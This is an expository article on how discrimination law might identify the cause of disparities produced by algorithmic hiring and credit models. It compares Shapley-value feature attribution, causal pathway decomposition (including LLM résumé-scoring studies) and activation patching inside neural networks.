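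Supporters of the Shapley value point to its mathematical properties. The shares add up to the total, features with identical effects get identical shares, and a feature that never changes anything gets zero. If the quantity being divided is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares of those two. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with all of these properties. But his proof assumes the value function has already been chosen, so it does not determine whether to equalise a feature or drop it.

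Title VII gives some reason to prefer dropping the feature. The statute concerns what an employment practice causes, and a practice is something the employer does. An employer controls whether it requires referrals, but not how many people in Group 2 know somebody at the company. Equalising the rates comes closer to measuring how far the groups' different circumstances explain the result, and under the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion an employer might use that measurement to argue that the cause was external.

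### From random replacement to signed shares

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick applied this reasoning to whole groups. They measured a feature's influence by replacing each person's value with one drawn at random from the population, while leaving the person's other features alone. The random draw breaks the link between the feature and everything correlated with it, including group membership. The analyst can then measure the change in one person's result, a group's selection rate or the difference between two groups. In the two-feature model, with groups of equal size, randomly replacing A cuts the gap by 20.25 points and randomly replacing B cuts it by 9.75. These figures match the Shapley shares from equalising the rates, but calculating them doesn't require averaging over orders. The paper also used the Shapley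 value for models in which features interact in more complicated ways.

The next year Datta and a partly different group of colleagues looked for proxies inside the program that computes a decision. They treated a model as a series of small calculations and counted an intermediate result as a proxy if it was strongly associated with the protected characteristic and changing it changed the output. A person then judged whether using the proxy was acceptable. If it was not, a repair procedure replaced the intermediate result with a constant.

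This method covers a network that selects people whose traits X and Y match, a case that HUD's abandoned input-by-input defence would have missed. No single input is at fault, but the match is an intermediate result that meets both conditions, so a claimant could name "selecting people whose X and Y match" as the practice. The method is easiest to apply to decision trees and other models whose steps a person can read.

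Scott Lundberg, who had helped create SHAP, a popular program for estimating the Shapley values of single predictions, proposed a simpler approach in 2020. The analyst computes every applicant's Shapley values and compares the two groups' averages for each feature. Each person's values add up to the difference between that person's score and the average score, so the differences between the groups' average values add up to the gap in their average scores. In 2023, Bishwamittra Ghosh, Debabrota Basu and Kuldeep Meel proposed fairness influence functions, which measure the effect of a combination of features separately instead of dividing it among those features. This would suit the 15 points in the two-feature model that neither A nor B accounts for alone.

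The field was still small when Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues surveyed it in *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024). Most of the research they found was about what an individual would have to change to get a different result, and only a couple of the methods used features and Shapley values.

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, added statistical tests to the decomposition. Their method first divides an outcome, such as the selection rate, between the groups, and then divides each group's part among the features. A feature's contribution to the disparity is its contribution for one group minus its contribution for the other. With only two groups, the first stage just restates the gap. The second stage is more useful because it gives each feature a plus or minus sign and a margin of error.

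One test of this approach used American census records of 48,842 people and a model that predicted from age, education, weekly hours and marital status whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Among people who did earn that much, the share the model correctly identified was about 24 percentage points higher for men than for women. Age contributed 21.5 points to this disparity and weekly hours contributed 14. Education contributed about 3, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and marital status contributed minus 15.

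The minus sign means that marital status narrowed the gap. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues still list it among the features that generate gender unfairness, because its contributions for men and women differ significantly. They also mention earlier research that treated proxies for gender, such as marital status, as the main source of the problem. A claimant who relied on the paper's description and named marital status as the practice would be challenging the one feature that, on these figures, clearly worked in women's favour.

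Age came first in the same test under all five rules that the researchers tried for dividing the gap among features, but its share ranged from 54% to 170% of the gap. A share can exceed 100% when other features offset it. The evidence for women is also more limited than the size of the data set suggests, because the test records included only 501 high-earning women, compared with 2,862 high-earning men.

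### Shares without a disparity, and a disparity without shares

Offsetting contributions can hide a problem or suggest one that is not there. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues warn that large feature-level differences between groups can cancel out and leave no overall gap. Mougan Navarro (2025) proved in a University of Southampton doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, that Lundberg's decomposition is neither sufficient nor necessary for demographic parity. Demographic parity means that a model's output is statistically independent of group membership, so for a yes-or-no decision, selection rates are equal across groups.

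The proof that it is not sufficient uses a model with two features, each of them 1 or 0 with equal probability. The score is the first feature minus the second. People whose two features match belong to one group, and everybody else belongs to the other. Within each group, either feature is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so its Shapley values have the same distribution in both groups and the decomposition shows no disparity. Yet everyone in the matching group scores 0, while the others score either 1 or −1. If the employer selects people who score above 0.5, it selects nobody from the matching group and half of the other group.

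The method attributes none of this 50-point disparity to any feature, but the result is less damaging than it looks. The method divides the gap in average scores, and the two groups have the same average. The disparity appears only when the employer applies a threshold. If the analyst computes Shapley values for the final decision, 1 for selection and 0 for rejection, each feature gets 25 of the 50 points. Some of the tools that Blattner and colleagues tested could work with decisions as well as scores. An expert who decomposes only the scores therefore leaves out the threshold, a part of the practice that helped produce the disparity.

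Suppose a score is the sum of two features. One group tends to do well on the first and badly on the second, and the other group does the reverse. The total scores can have exactly the same distribution in both groups, so the selection rates are equal at any threshold. But each feature still contributes differently in each group, so a report on this model would list two apparent drivers of a disparity that does not exist. An analyst should measure the total disparity before attributing it to features, and a court should be wary of a chart of drivers that omits the total.

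Mougan Navarro also shows why looking at the protected characteristic's own share is not enough. If a model ignores the characteristic, its Shapley value may be zero for every applicant even though the model's scores still depend on it through another feature. He proposes testing whether a second model can guess a person's group from all of that person's Shapley values together. If it cannot, selection rates must also be equal. The test is stricter than disparate impact law because the original model could fail it even when selection rates are equal.

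### Testing the tools on lending models

These examples show what could go wrong. The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford's business school. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures helped fund the work. Blattner and colleagues used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build four models that predicted whether credit card applicants would default. Two were simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The other two, a large neural network and an XGBoost model, which adds the results of many small decision trees, used hundreds of features.

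The researchers then asked technology companies to name the ten features that contributed most to the disparity between racial or ethnic minority applicants and others. Six companies took part, some with more than one method, and the researchers added three methods based on free software. The records did not state anyone's race or ethnicity, so the researchers inferred it. Approval rates for minority applicants were between 66% and 81% of the rate for others, depending on the model.

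Nobody knew the true causes of the disparity, so the researchers could not check whether the lists were correct. Instead, they compared the named features with features picked at random. In one test they reweighted the data until the two groups had the same distribution of a named feature, such as the number of bankruptcies, and measured the disparity again. The table gives the average rise in the ratio of approval rates. Before reweighting, the ratios were between 0.57 and 0.67 at the threshold used for this test.

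| Model | One named feature | One random feature | Three named features | Three random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Small neural network | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| XGBoost | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Large neural network | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The tools clearly did better than chance on the large models, where a bad guess is easy to make, but on the small ones a random feature did almost as well. Methods that combined a feature's SHAP values with its correlation with minority status beat a single random feature 98% of the time. Methods that did not account for how much the model relied on a feature beat one only 19% of the time. One of these looked for the features that best predicted minority status. The others set aside or changed one feature at a time, an approach lenders have used widely.

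Reweighting is limited as evidence of causation because it changes correlated inputs together. If the analyst gives more weight to white applicants with several bankruptcies, the reweighted group will also contain more people with missed payments, high balances and everything else that goes with bankruptcy. The disparity falls because of all these changes combined. Blattner and colleagues say that a "driver" in this test means a change in the mix of applicants, not in one isolated input. The result is therefore closer to an association than to the effect of an intervention.

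In their second test, they changed all ten named features in the direction that should have helped minority applicants and left the others unchanged. For the logistic regression, the gap in average predicted risk fell from 0.57 standard deviations to 0.05. For XGBoost it fell only to 0.51, and for the large neural network only from 0.56 to 0.48. The ratio of approval rates got worse for both large models. Changing the listed features improved that ratio for only 4% of the XGBoost lists and 14% of the neural network lists.

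Part of the trouble is that neither raising nor lowering a feature helps every applicant. In a flexible model, a higher balance may raise one applicant's predicted risk and lower another's, so a change that helps on average can push some people below the threshold. In the large models, changing ten features on their own did not account for much of the disparity, although the same tools had picked out features strongly associated with it. This would be a problem for a claimant who has to prove that a named feature caused a difference in approvals.

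In an earlier workshop paper, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) tried the remedy that lenders traditionally use. They followed two sets of recommendations to drop the named features, then retrained the models. Disparities did not fall significantly, and the models often became much less accurate. Automated searches for a fairer model, which did not start from a list of causes, did better.

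Removing a feature and retraining the model differs from dropping a requirement in the two-feature model, where everything else stayed fixed. A retrained model can assign new weights to the remaining features. Without the number of bankruptcies, for example, it may rely more on missed payments and produce the disparity again. So a feature may have contributed to the decisions that a claimant is challenging even if a new model without it would be no fairer. The feature's contribution to those decisions bears on causation, while the new model's fairness bears on whether the employer or lender had a less discriminatory alternative.

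The study's limits apply to all of these results. The credit bureau masked many of the features' descriptions, so the companies could not use their judgment about what those features meant. The models had not gone through the repeated testing and revision a lender would do. Only two sets of recommendations relied on dropping features. Blattner and colleagues also caution that they cannot confirm that the named features were the most important causes of the disparities.

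### Correlated features and the input fallacy

Correlated features can make even a correct calculation misleading. Suppose the employer in the two-feature model adds a third question, C, which asks whether the applicant has been continuously employed. Every applicant's answer to C matches their answer to A, so a model that requires A, B and C selects the same people as before. Dropping either A or C alone changes nothing, because the other still excludes the same applicants. An expert who removed one feature at a time would therefore conclude that employment gaps had no effect. The Shapley value does better, but asking about gaps twice cuts A's share almost in half, from 22.5 points to 12.5, with another 12.5 for C and 5 for B.

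Many real features carry overlapping information about a person's group, though they are rarely exact copies. Fragkathoulas and colleagues cite postcodes, personality tests and words in résumés, which can stand in for race, disability and gender. The law professor Talia Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that, because of this overlap, discrimination can't be policed by examining a model's inputs. She used mortgage data to simulate a lender that sets prices by algorithm.

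Gillis rules out the available remedies. Removing race from the data achieves little, because a flexible model can recover much of the same information from the other inputs. Removing the obvious proxies doesn't solve the problem either, because almost every input is correlated with race to some degree and many also predict default, so there is no natural place to stop. A list of approved inputs isn't safe, because even a respectable input such as income reflects earlier discrimination. A model that takes account of race can sometimes produce smaller disparities than one that doesn't, for instance when the same fact predicts default differently in different groups. Gillis concludes that regulators should examine outcomes, which they could do by running a lender's model on a standard population of applicants and looking at the resulting prices.

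The FinRegLab results support Gillis on remedies, since dropping the named features had so little effect. They are less decisive on whether an input can be named as a cause, because Gillis is mainly concerned with whether controlling inputs can ensure a fair result, while a claimant only has to show that a particular practice contributed to an unfair one. In addition, the calculations in this section change an input and measure the effect on the outcome, rather than judging the input by its correlation with race alone. This is much closer to what Gillis recommends than a list of forbidden variables would be.

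The best way to handle correlated proxies is to name a family of features. If the analyst treats A and C as a single player in the Shapley calculation, their joint share is 22.5 points again, so the employer cannot lower the attributed share by asking for the same information twice. In a realistic example from Blattner and colleagues, a refusal by a logistic regression might be attributed to past mortgage delinquency, while a larger model has separate features for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. When the researchers grouped related features in this way, much of the disagreement among the better tools disappeared, but this does not establish whether competent analysts would agree in general.

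Someone still has to decide which features belong to a family. Correlation is too broad a test, because mortgage delinquency also correlates with income, postcode and much else, and a family that included all of these might contain most of the model's features. The congressional memorandum of 1991 provides a better test. It allowed a court to combine Alabama's height and weight rules because both measured strength. By that reasoning, a claimant could name all the late-payment features together because they record the same kind of conduct, but could not add the applicant's postcode merely because it correlates with them.

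## The view that a causal pathway can be named

On the pathway view, the practice is the model's reliance on a particular route from group membership to the decision. Naming only a feature, or a family of features, leaves out how the groups came to differ on it. Schools, past employers and acquaintances shape an application before the model processes it, and one fact can affect the decision by more than one route. For example, an applicant with an unbroken work history gets credit for the history itself, and may also know more people who can refer them.

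Researchers draw these routes as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one fact to another means the first may influence the second. A fact on a route from group membership to the decision is a mediator. In the two-feature model, arrows run from group membership to A (no employment gap) and B (a referral), and from A and B to the decision. No arrow runs directly from group membership to the decision, because the model never receives group membership as an input.

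### Effects along a path

Let Y(1) be the decision an applicant would get as a member of Group 1, with 1 for selection and 0 for rejection, and let Y(2) be the decision the same person would get as a member of Group 2. W(1) and W(2) are the mediators that person would have in each case. Y(1, W(2)) is then the decision on someone whom the model treats as a member of Group 1, but whose schooling, work history and referrals are the ones they would have had in Group 2. If E is the average over all applicants, the usual definitions are:

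Total effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(2)]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, W(2))] − E[Y(2)]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, W(2))]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. A path-specific effect is the effect along a single chain of causes. To measure the effect through the employment record, the analyst sets A to its Group 1 value and leaves B unchanged.

In the two-feature model, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is the whole 30 points. The path through the employment record accounts for 18 points if referrals stay at Group 2's rate, and for 22.5 if they have already risen to Group 1's. These figures match those for equalising feature A first or second, because changing a pathway is the same as changing a feature when no mediator influences another.

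Nobody can observe Y(1, W(2)), because it mixes one person's circumstances in two groups. An analyst can estimate its average from data on both groups. If Z stands for background facts such as age, the formula is

E[Y(1, W(2))] = Σ E[Y | Group 1, w, z] × P(w | Group 2, z) × P(z)

The analyst takes Group 1's selection rate among people with mediators w and background z, weights it by how common those mediators are in Group 2, and adds up the results for every combination of w and z.

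This works only if no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables in the graph. The condition is easier to meet for a model than for a manager, since an analyst with all the inputs knows everything the model used. But to separate two mediators, the analyst also needs to know what influenced both of them. For example, a factory closure may have interrupted people's careers and also scattered the colleagues who would have referred them. An analyst who didn't know about the closure could mistake one path for another. The groups must also overlap in their other characteristics. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, imagine a hiring pool in which all the women have a PhD and all the men have a master's degree. No amount of data from that pool could separate the effect of gender from the effect of the degree.

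### When one feature influences another

Suppose that an unbroken work history leads to referrals, because people who stay in work keep up with their colleagues. In both groups, 85% of applicants without an employment gap have a referral, compared with 35% of those with one. As before, 80% of Group 1 have no employment gap and 75% have a referral, while in Group 2 the shares are 50% and 60%. But the two features occur together more often than before. The model selects 68% of Group 1 and 42.5% of Group 2, a difference of 25.5 points.

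If an analyst drops each requirement in turn, the Shapley calculation still attributes 5.25 of the 25.5 points to referrals, even though group membership now affects referrals only through employment gaps. The graph has an arrow from the employment record to referrals but none from the group to referrals, so all 25.5 points come through paths that start with the employment record.

The data do not establish which way the new arrow points. Referrals may come first, because they help people into steady jobs. The same data fit that graph too, provided the group separately affects the employment record. The path that begins with referrals then accounts for not zero but 10.6 or 13.6 points, depending on the order of the calculation. An analyst might prefer the first graph because it needs fewer arrows, but a court would want evidence about how people get referrals.

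A court might also consider referrals a legitimate criterion and employment gaps an illegitimate one. It would then want to separate two paths from the employment record to the decision in the first graph, one direct and one through referrals. To do this, an analyst has to know whether the members of Group 2 who have unbroken histories are the same people who would have had them in Group 1, which no data can show. Depending on the answer, the forbidden path accounts for anywhere from 0.5 to 10.5 points.

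*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives a condition that avoids this difficulty. An analyst lists the mediators that business necessity justifies, and the software removes the effects of group membership that don't pass through any of them. The list must be "backward closed", which means that if it contains a mediator, it must also contain every mediator that group membership affects and that directly influences the first. So a court that permitted referrals would have to permit employment records too. Stronger assumptions can sometimes replace this rule. For example, if nobody would lose an unbroken history by belonging to Group 1 instead of Group 2, the forbidden path accounts for exactly 10.5 points.

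### The Standard Fairness Model

Justifying an arrow, or the lack of one, between every pair of facts about applicants is hard. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) reduced the task by dividing an observed disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) developed this approach into a template, the Standard Fairness Model. The analyst sorts the variables into four groups: the protected characteristic, background facts that it does not cause, mediators that it may cause, and the outcome. The template allows an association between the characteristic and the background facts, but otherwise assumes that no hidden causes link the groups. It does not specify how the mediators influence one another.

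For Groups 1 and 2, the decomposition is

Disparity = direct effect (2 → 1) − indirect effect (1 → 2) − spurious effect (1 → 2)

The last two effects have minus signs only because the formula measures them in the opposite direction. A spurious effect comes from background facts that group membership did not cause. For example, if one group's applicants happen to be younger and the model favours older people, that group does worse.

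Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the approach with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. In their data, men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. In one simplified account, the university ignores gender, but men are 20 points more likely to apply to science departments, and applying there raises the chance of admission by 70 points, so the disparity is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points. In the other, department makes no difference, and the university raises men's chance of admission by 14 points. Both accounts produce the same disparity, but only the second involves direct discrimination. Comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department would distinguish the two accounts.

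Lawyers like the pathway view because its categories match distinctions that anti-discrimination law already draws. Plečko and Bareinboim associate the direct effect with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their group, and the other two effects with disparate impact. They treat business necessity as a decision about which mediators to allow. A 30-point disparity can then be divided into separate amounts, and the employer can defend some while conceding others.

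The template cannot provide such a list for the two-feature model because it groups employment records and referrals together as mediators. Separating their effects requires further assumptions. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that the finer the effect an analyst wants to measure, the more likely it is that observational data cannot determine it.

*Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) presented FACTS, an early method for dividing a disparity among causal paths. FACTS finds every path that could link the group to the model's output, including those that run through background facts, and treats the paths as the players in a Shapley calculation. For each set of paths, the applicant's true group affects the output only along those paths, while a randomly drawn group affects it along the others. When the direction of an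 arrow between features is unknown, FACTS merges those features. In the example with linked features, it would treat employment records and referrals as one variable and attribute all 25.5 points to that variable.

Pan and colleagues tried FACTS on health records of 14,704 people, with a model that predicted survival over 15 years more often for white people than for others. The largest contribution, 3.2 percentage points, came through poverty and eligibility for food programmes. When they divided the disparity among features, a blood test for inflammation contributed about 1 point. FACTS attributed 0.6 points of that to a path from race directly to the test result and 0.3 to a path that went through poverty first. A feature-level chart would not show the path through poverty, which is the one a policy against poverty might change.

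### PopResume

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, March 2026) is the most detailed application of pathway analysis to hiring. Collections of real résumés seldom record race or sex, so researchers often put different names on the same résumé. But pathway analysis requires the usual links between a person's name, home, education and experience, and changing only the name breaks them.

Yu and colleagues therefore built artificial applicants from population statistics. They sampled working people aged 18 to 44 from a 2023 Census Bureau survey, which gave each person's sex, race, age, state and education. They used a long-running household survey to predict years of experience. First names came from Social Security records for the person's sex and age, and surnames from census figures for race. Fixed rules then turned each profile into a résumé with invented schools and employers. This produced 60,884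 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

The researchers treated education and years of experience as the business necessity path, and names and states as what they called the redlining path, named after the practice of refusing services to particular neighbourhoods. Since either set of facts might influence the other, they averaged each path's effect over the two possible orders, as the Shapley value does.

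Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the text résumés from 0 to 100 for suitability. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored pictures of the résumés, with and without a computer-generated photo of the applicant. Five jobs, three formats, two protected characteristics and four models per format gave 120 comparisons. The table gives some of the results for sex. A positive number means the effect favoured men.

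| Model and job | Total effect | Direct | Through education and experience | Through name and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03 | −0.88 | 1.63 | −0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, schoolteachers | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accountants | 2.34 | 3.37 | 2.02 | −3.05 |
| InternVL2 8B, construction labourers, no photo | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| InternVL2 8B, construction labourers, photo | 7.16 | 7.36 | 0.19 | −0.39 |

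A simple comparison can miss effects that offset each other. For software developers, the total effect on GPT-4o-mini's scores was indistinguishable from zero, but education and experience helped men by about as much as the other two paths helped women. Direct and indirect effects cancelled out in this way in six of the 120 comparisons. In 53, both the qualifications path and the name-and-state path had a statistically significant effect. Only six comparisons had a significant effect through qualifications alone, and another six through names and states alone, so a claimant usually could not have attributed a disparity to a single path.

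Photos noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of the 20 pairs compared. For InternVL2 and construction labourers, it rose from 0.14 points to 7.36.

The direct effects for résumés without photos are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of 80 comparisons, even though these résumés did not state the applicant's sex or race. They conclude that the models inferred sex or race from names or education. But an effect that works through a name belongs to the name path. Once an applicant's age, name, state, education and experience are fixed, nothing else in a résumé without a photo depends on sex or race, so the true direct effect should be zero.

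Much of the reported effect probably comes from how it was measured. To make estimation easier, the researchers sorted first names into broad types, such as male, female and neutral, and grouped states into four regions and education into three levels. Any influence of the lost detail can be counted as a direct effect. The calculation also requires men and women to overlap in name type, and they barely do, because few men have typically female names. An expert who told a court that GPT-4o-mini discriminated directly against male software developers might be describing the effect of their names.

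Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check their estimates against a known truth, and suggest planting a bias in a model to see whether the method finds it. They also measure scores rather than selection rates, and whether a difference of one or two points affects who gets an interview depends on the threshold. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current screening tools.

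### Who decides which routes are permitted

Using PopResume's labels means deciding legal questions in advance. Yu and colleagues put education on the business necessity path, yet Duke Power lost *Griggs* over an education requirement. An analyst who assumes at the start that a criterion is job related has decided the second step of the case before the first is over. Yu and colleagues also prejudge the name-and-state path by calling it impermissible under Title VII. In a disparate impact case, an employer may still try to justify that path, for instance by showing that a job requires someone who lives nearby.

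The paper presents its sorting of paths as only one possibility, since fairness depends on legal and social context. The sensible use of the method is to report how much of the disparity runs through each path, without labeling the path fair or unfair. The claimant can then challenge a path, and the employer can bring evidence about the mediators on it.

### Errors in the graph

A more basic objection is that the graph is an assumption. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that most of the risk lies in the missing arrows, because leaving an arrow out rules out an influence, while drawing one only allows for it. Rahmattalabi and Xiang note that small errors in the graph can change the conclusion. This happened in the example with linked features, where reversing one arrow moved the contribution of the path that begins with referrals from zero to at least 10.6 points.

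Supporters reply that an assumption drawn in a causal diagram can at least be challenged. An employer that disputes an arrow can have a recruiter explain where referrals come from. Someone who relies on a feature chart makes assumptions about the same relationships without stating them.

Another answer is to consider every plausible graph instead of choosing one. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use an algorithm to find all the graphs compatible with the data, then remove those that conflict with knowledge of the subject. For each remaining graph, they generate many possible values of the effect that fit the data, and they report a range that covers them. They tested this on COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to predict reoffending, and found a positive spurious effect on the scores of African-American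 defendants and a negative direct effect of older age.

A range may be enough for a claimant, because section 2000e-2(k) requires proof that a practice causes a disparate impact, but not proof of its exact share. In the example with linked features, the path from the employment record accounts for at least 11.9 points whichever way the arrow points, while the path from referrals may account for none, so the claimant would do better to name the employment record. But with real data and dozens of mediators, the range may well include zero for every path, and the method would then identify no path for the claimant to plead.

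### Whether race or sex can be a cause

All of these definitions depend on what would happen if a person belonged to a different group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this approach misunderstands what groups are. A causal graph represents sex as a trait that a person has first and that then causes other things, such as their choice of department. Analysts who use such a graph also assume modularity, meaning that they can change one arrow without affecting the others.

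Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of these supposed effects are part of what being a woman means in a particular society. If women's education, work and standing all changed, the category "woman" would change too. On this account, nobody can remove the effects of sex while keeping sex the same, so dividing them into direct and indirect effects has no clear meaning. They propose diagrams that show what makes up a social group, which people could use to argue about which practices wrong its members.

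Rahmattalabi and Xiang answer by changing the cause from a person's race or sex to a decision-maker's perception of it at a particular moment, building on work by Greiner and Rubin in 2011. Experimenters can manipulate perception, for example by sending employers the same résumé under different names. The analyst must say when the perception occurs and what produces it, because a name and a postcode may have different effects. Anything already settled by then, such as the applicant's education, counts as background and not as an effect.

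This makes the causal claim much clearer, but it suits disparate treatment better than disparate impact. The two-feature model isn't given applicants' group, so changing their perceived group would change none of its decisions, and the effect would be zero despite a 30-point disparity. If the change in perception were moved back to the applicants' schooldays, their employment records would again count as a consequence of it, but the effect would be much harder to estimate, as Rahmattalabi and Xiang admit.

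For disparate impact, the better reply is to interpret the 18 points more narrowly, as the change in Group 2's selection rate if its members had unbroken work histories as often as Group 1's members do, rather than as the effect of changing someone's race. This claim holds up fairly well against Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection because it concerns employment records and a model's response to them. But it no longer treats race as the first cause on the path, and when the features are independent, it is the same as the feature calculation.

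### Pathways that begin outside the company

Even a correct graph contains arrows for which the employer is not responsible. In the first account of Berkeley, the 14-point disparity is the product of 0.2, which comes from applicants' choices, and 0.7, which comes from the university's admissions. The disparity would disappear without either factor, but only the second is something the university does. Rahmattalabi and Xiang similarly argue that a single organisation may not be liable for discrimination along an entire pathway.

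In *Griggs*, Duke Power was liable only for using the diploma, not for the unequal schooling behind it. The employer's practice is best understood as the last part of the path, from the mediator to the decision, while the earlier part explains why that practice falls more heavily on one group. If courts adopted the Justice Department's phrase "directly caused" and read it as the natural direct effect, neither a model that never received group membership nor Duke Power's diploma rule would have an effect that could create liability.

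Language models complicate this division. Plečko (2026) explains in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that in ordinary machine learning, a model supplies only the final step and takes applicants' backgrounds from the world. A generative model can also supply its own estimates of those backgrounds. Plečko's method measures how a disparity changes when the model's version of each step replaces the real one. Suppose an employer asks a language model to fill in missing details before scoring an application, and the model fills in fewer years of experience for women than they actually have. The model has then created part of the link between sex and experience, so the employer can't attribute all of it to society.

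## The view that a part inside the network can be named

A causal graph of applicants places the mediators outside the model, in schools, workplaces and circles of friends. A neural network also has internal mediators, which are the intermediate numbers it computes between the text of an application and the final score. Some of these numbers may carry information about the applicant's group. On this view, the practice is what one internal part does with that information, such as shifting the score according to a race the network inferred from the applicant's name.

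Naming a part inside the network has clear advantages over naming a pathway through society. The network's code determines which part feeds which, so analysts don't have to guess the direction of causation. An analyst who has the weights can also change a part and measure the result, which nobody can do with an applicant's schooling.

### Copying activity from one run to another

The usual test is activation patching. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that an internal part produces for a given input. Suppose an employer asks a language model whether to make an offer, and two applications are identical except that one comes from Connor and the other from Lakesha. The analyst takes four steps:

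1. Run the model on Connor's application and record the activation of every part.
2. Run it on Lakesha's application and record the probability that it answers "Yes".
3. Run Lakesha's application again, but overwrite one part's activation with the value from Connor's run, and let the rest of the network continue from there.
4. Measure how far the probability of "Yes" has moved.

If the probability is 52% for Connor and 40% for Lakesha, and the patched run gives 49%, the part carries 9 of the 12 points between them. In symbols,

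Effect of E = L(x | do(E = e′)) − L(x)

Here x is Lakesha's application, L is the output being measured, E is the part, e′ is that part's activation in Connor's run, and "do" marks an intervention. A part with no effect in this test may still matter if another part can perform the same function.

Ablation needs no second application. The analyst sets a part's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures what changes. The activation may never be zero in normal use, so zeroing it can disrupt the network in ways unrelated to group membership. A careful analyst therefore also disables the same number of randomly chosen parts and compares the results.

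Intervening takes more work than probing, which means training a small classifier to guess a person's group from a part's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports such a case in Mistral-7B, a language model prompted to predict how demographic groups would answer opinion surveys. A probe on a single attention head, a component that copies information from earlier words to the current one, came 21% to 31% closer to the groups' real answers than the model's own predictions did. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. An expert who testified only that a screening model "encodes race" would establish very little about causation.

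The two inputs can differ in something other than a name. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patched one layer at a time between prompts whose wording was associated with women or with men, and found the strongest effects in layers 0 to 7. This is weaker evidence of a location than it seems. The earliest layers hold little more than the words themselves, so overwriting a whole early layer comes close to swapping the prompt.

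### From one pair of prompts to a selection rate

Patching explains the difference between two outputs, while a disparity is a difference between averages over many people who differ in many ways. To connect them, the analyst has to disable the part for every applicant in the pool. Let d be an applicant's decision, 1 for selection and 0 for rejection, and let d* be the decision with the part disabled. Then

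Contribution to the disparity = average of (d − d*) in Group 1 − average of (d − d*) in Group 2

Suppose a network selects 600 of 1,000 applicants from Group 1 and 300 of 1,000 from Group 2. With the part disabled, the network selects 40 applicants from Group 1 that it had rejected and rejects 60 that it had selected, which leaves 580 selected. In Group 2, it selects 110 that it had rejected and rejects 50 that it had selected, which leaves 360. The gap in selection rates falls from 30 percentage points to 22, so the part contributes 8 points.

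This part changed 260 of the 2,000 decisions, or 13%, but another part could change just as many and leave the gap at 30 points, so the signs are essential. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, tested a method that ignores them. They worked with neurons, small units that each respond to some pattern in the input and add a fixed list of numbers to the network's running total. They ranked neurons by how much the activation differed, in either direction, between prompts such as "The Christian was applying for the job" and the same sentence with "Muslim". They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero.

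Llama-3.2-1B kept 99.49% of its performance on reasoning and general knowledge when at most 40 neurons were zeroed. But disabling more neurons sometimes raised its score on a bias test and sometimes lowered it, because the ranking used to choose the neurons had mixed those that pushed towards a stereotype with those that pushed against it.

Most patching experiments also measure shifts in probability, whereas a disparity in hiring is a difference in decisions. A shift from 40% to 49% changes no decision if the threshold for a yes is 50%. Most also compare pairs of applications that differ only in a name, which leaves out every other way the groups' applications differ, including the employment gaps and referrals that produce the whole disparity in the two-feature model.

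### From GPT-2 to sparse feature circuits

Jesse Vig and colleagues applied this kind of test to demographic bias in 2020. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, sentences about people in various occupations and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. They treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, much as a pathway analyst treats education, and calculated direct and indirect effects. A small subset of heads and neurons accounted for much of the effect.

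In 2023, Abhijith Chintam and colleagues looked for circuits in the same family of models. Circuits are subsets of a network's parts and connections that are said to carry out a given behaviour. The team used automated methods to find the components behind gender bias and altered only those. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) reports that this intervention substantially reduced stereotyping with minimal loss of overall performance.

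Both projects had to work with parts that are hard to interpret. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites the original network's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to match one recognisable idea.

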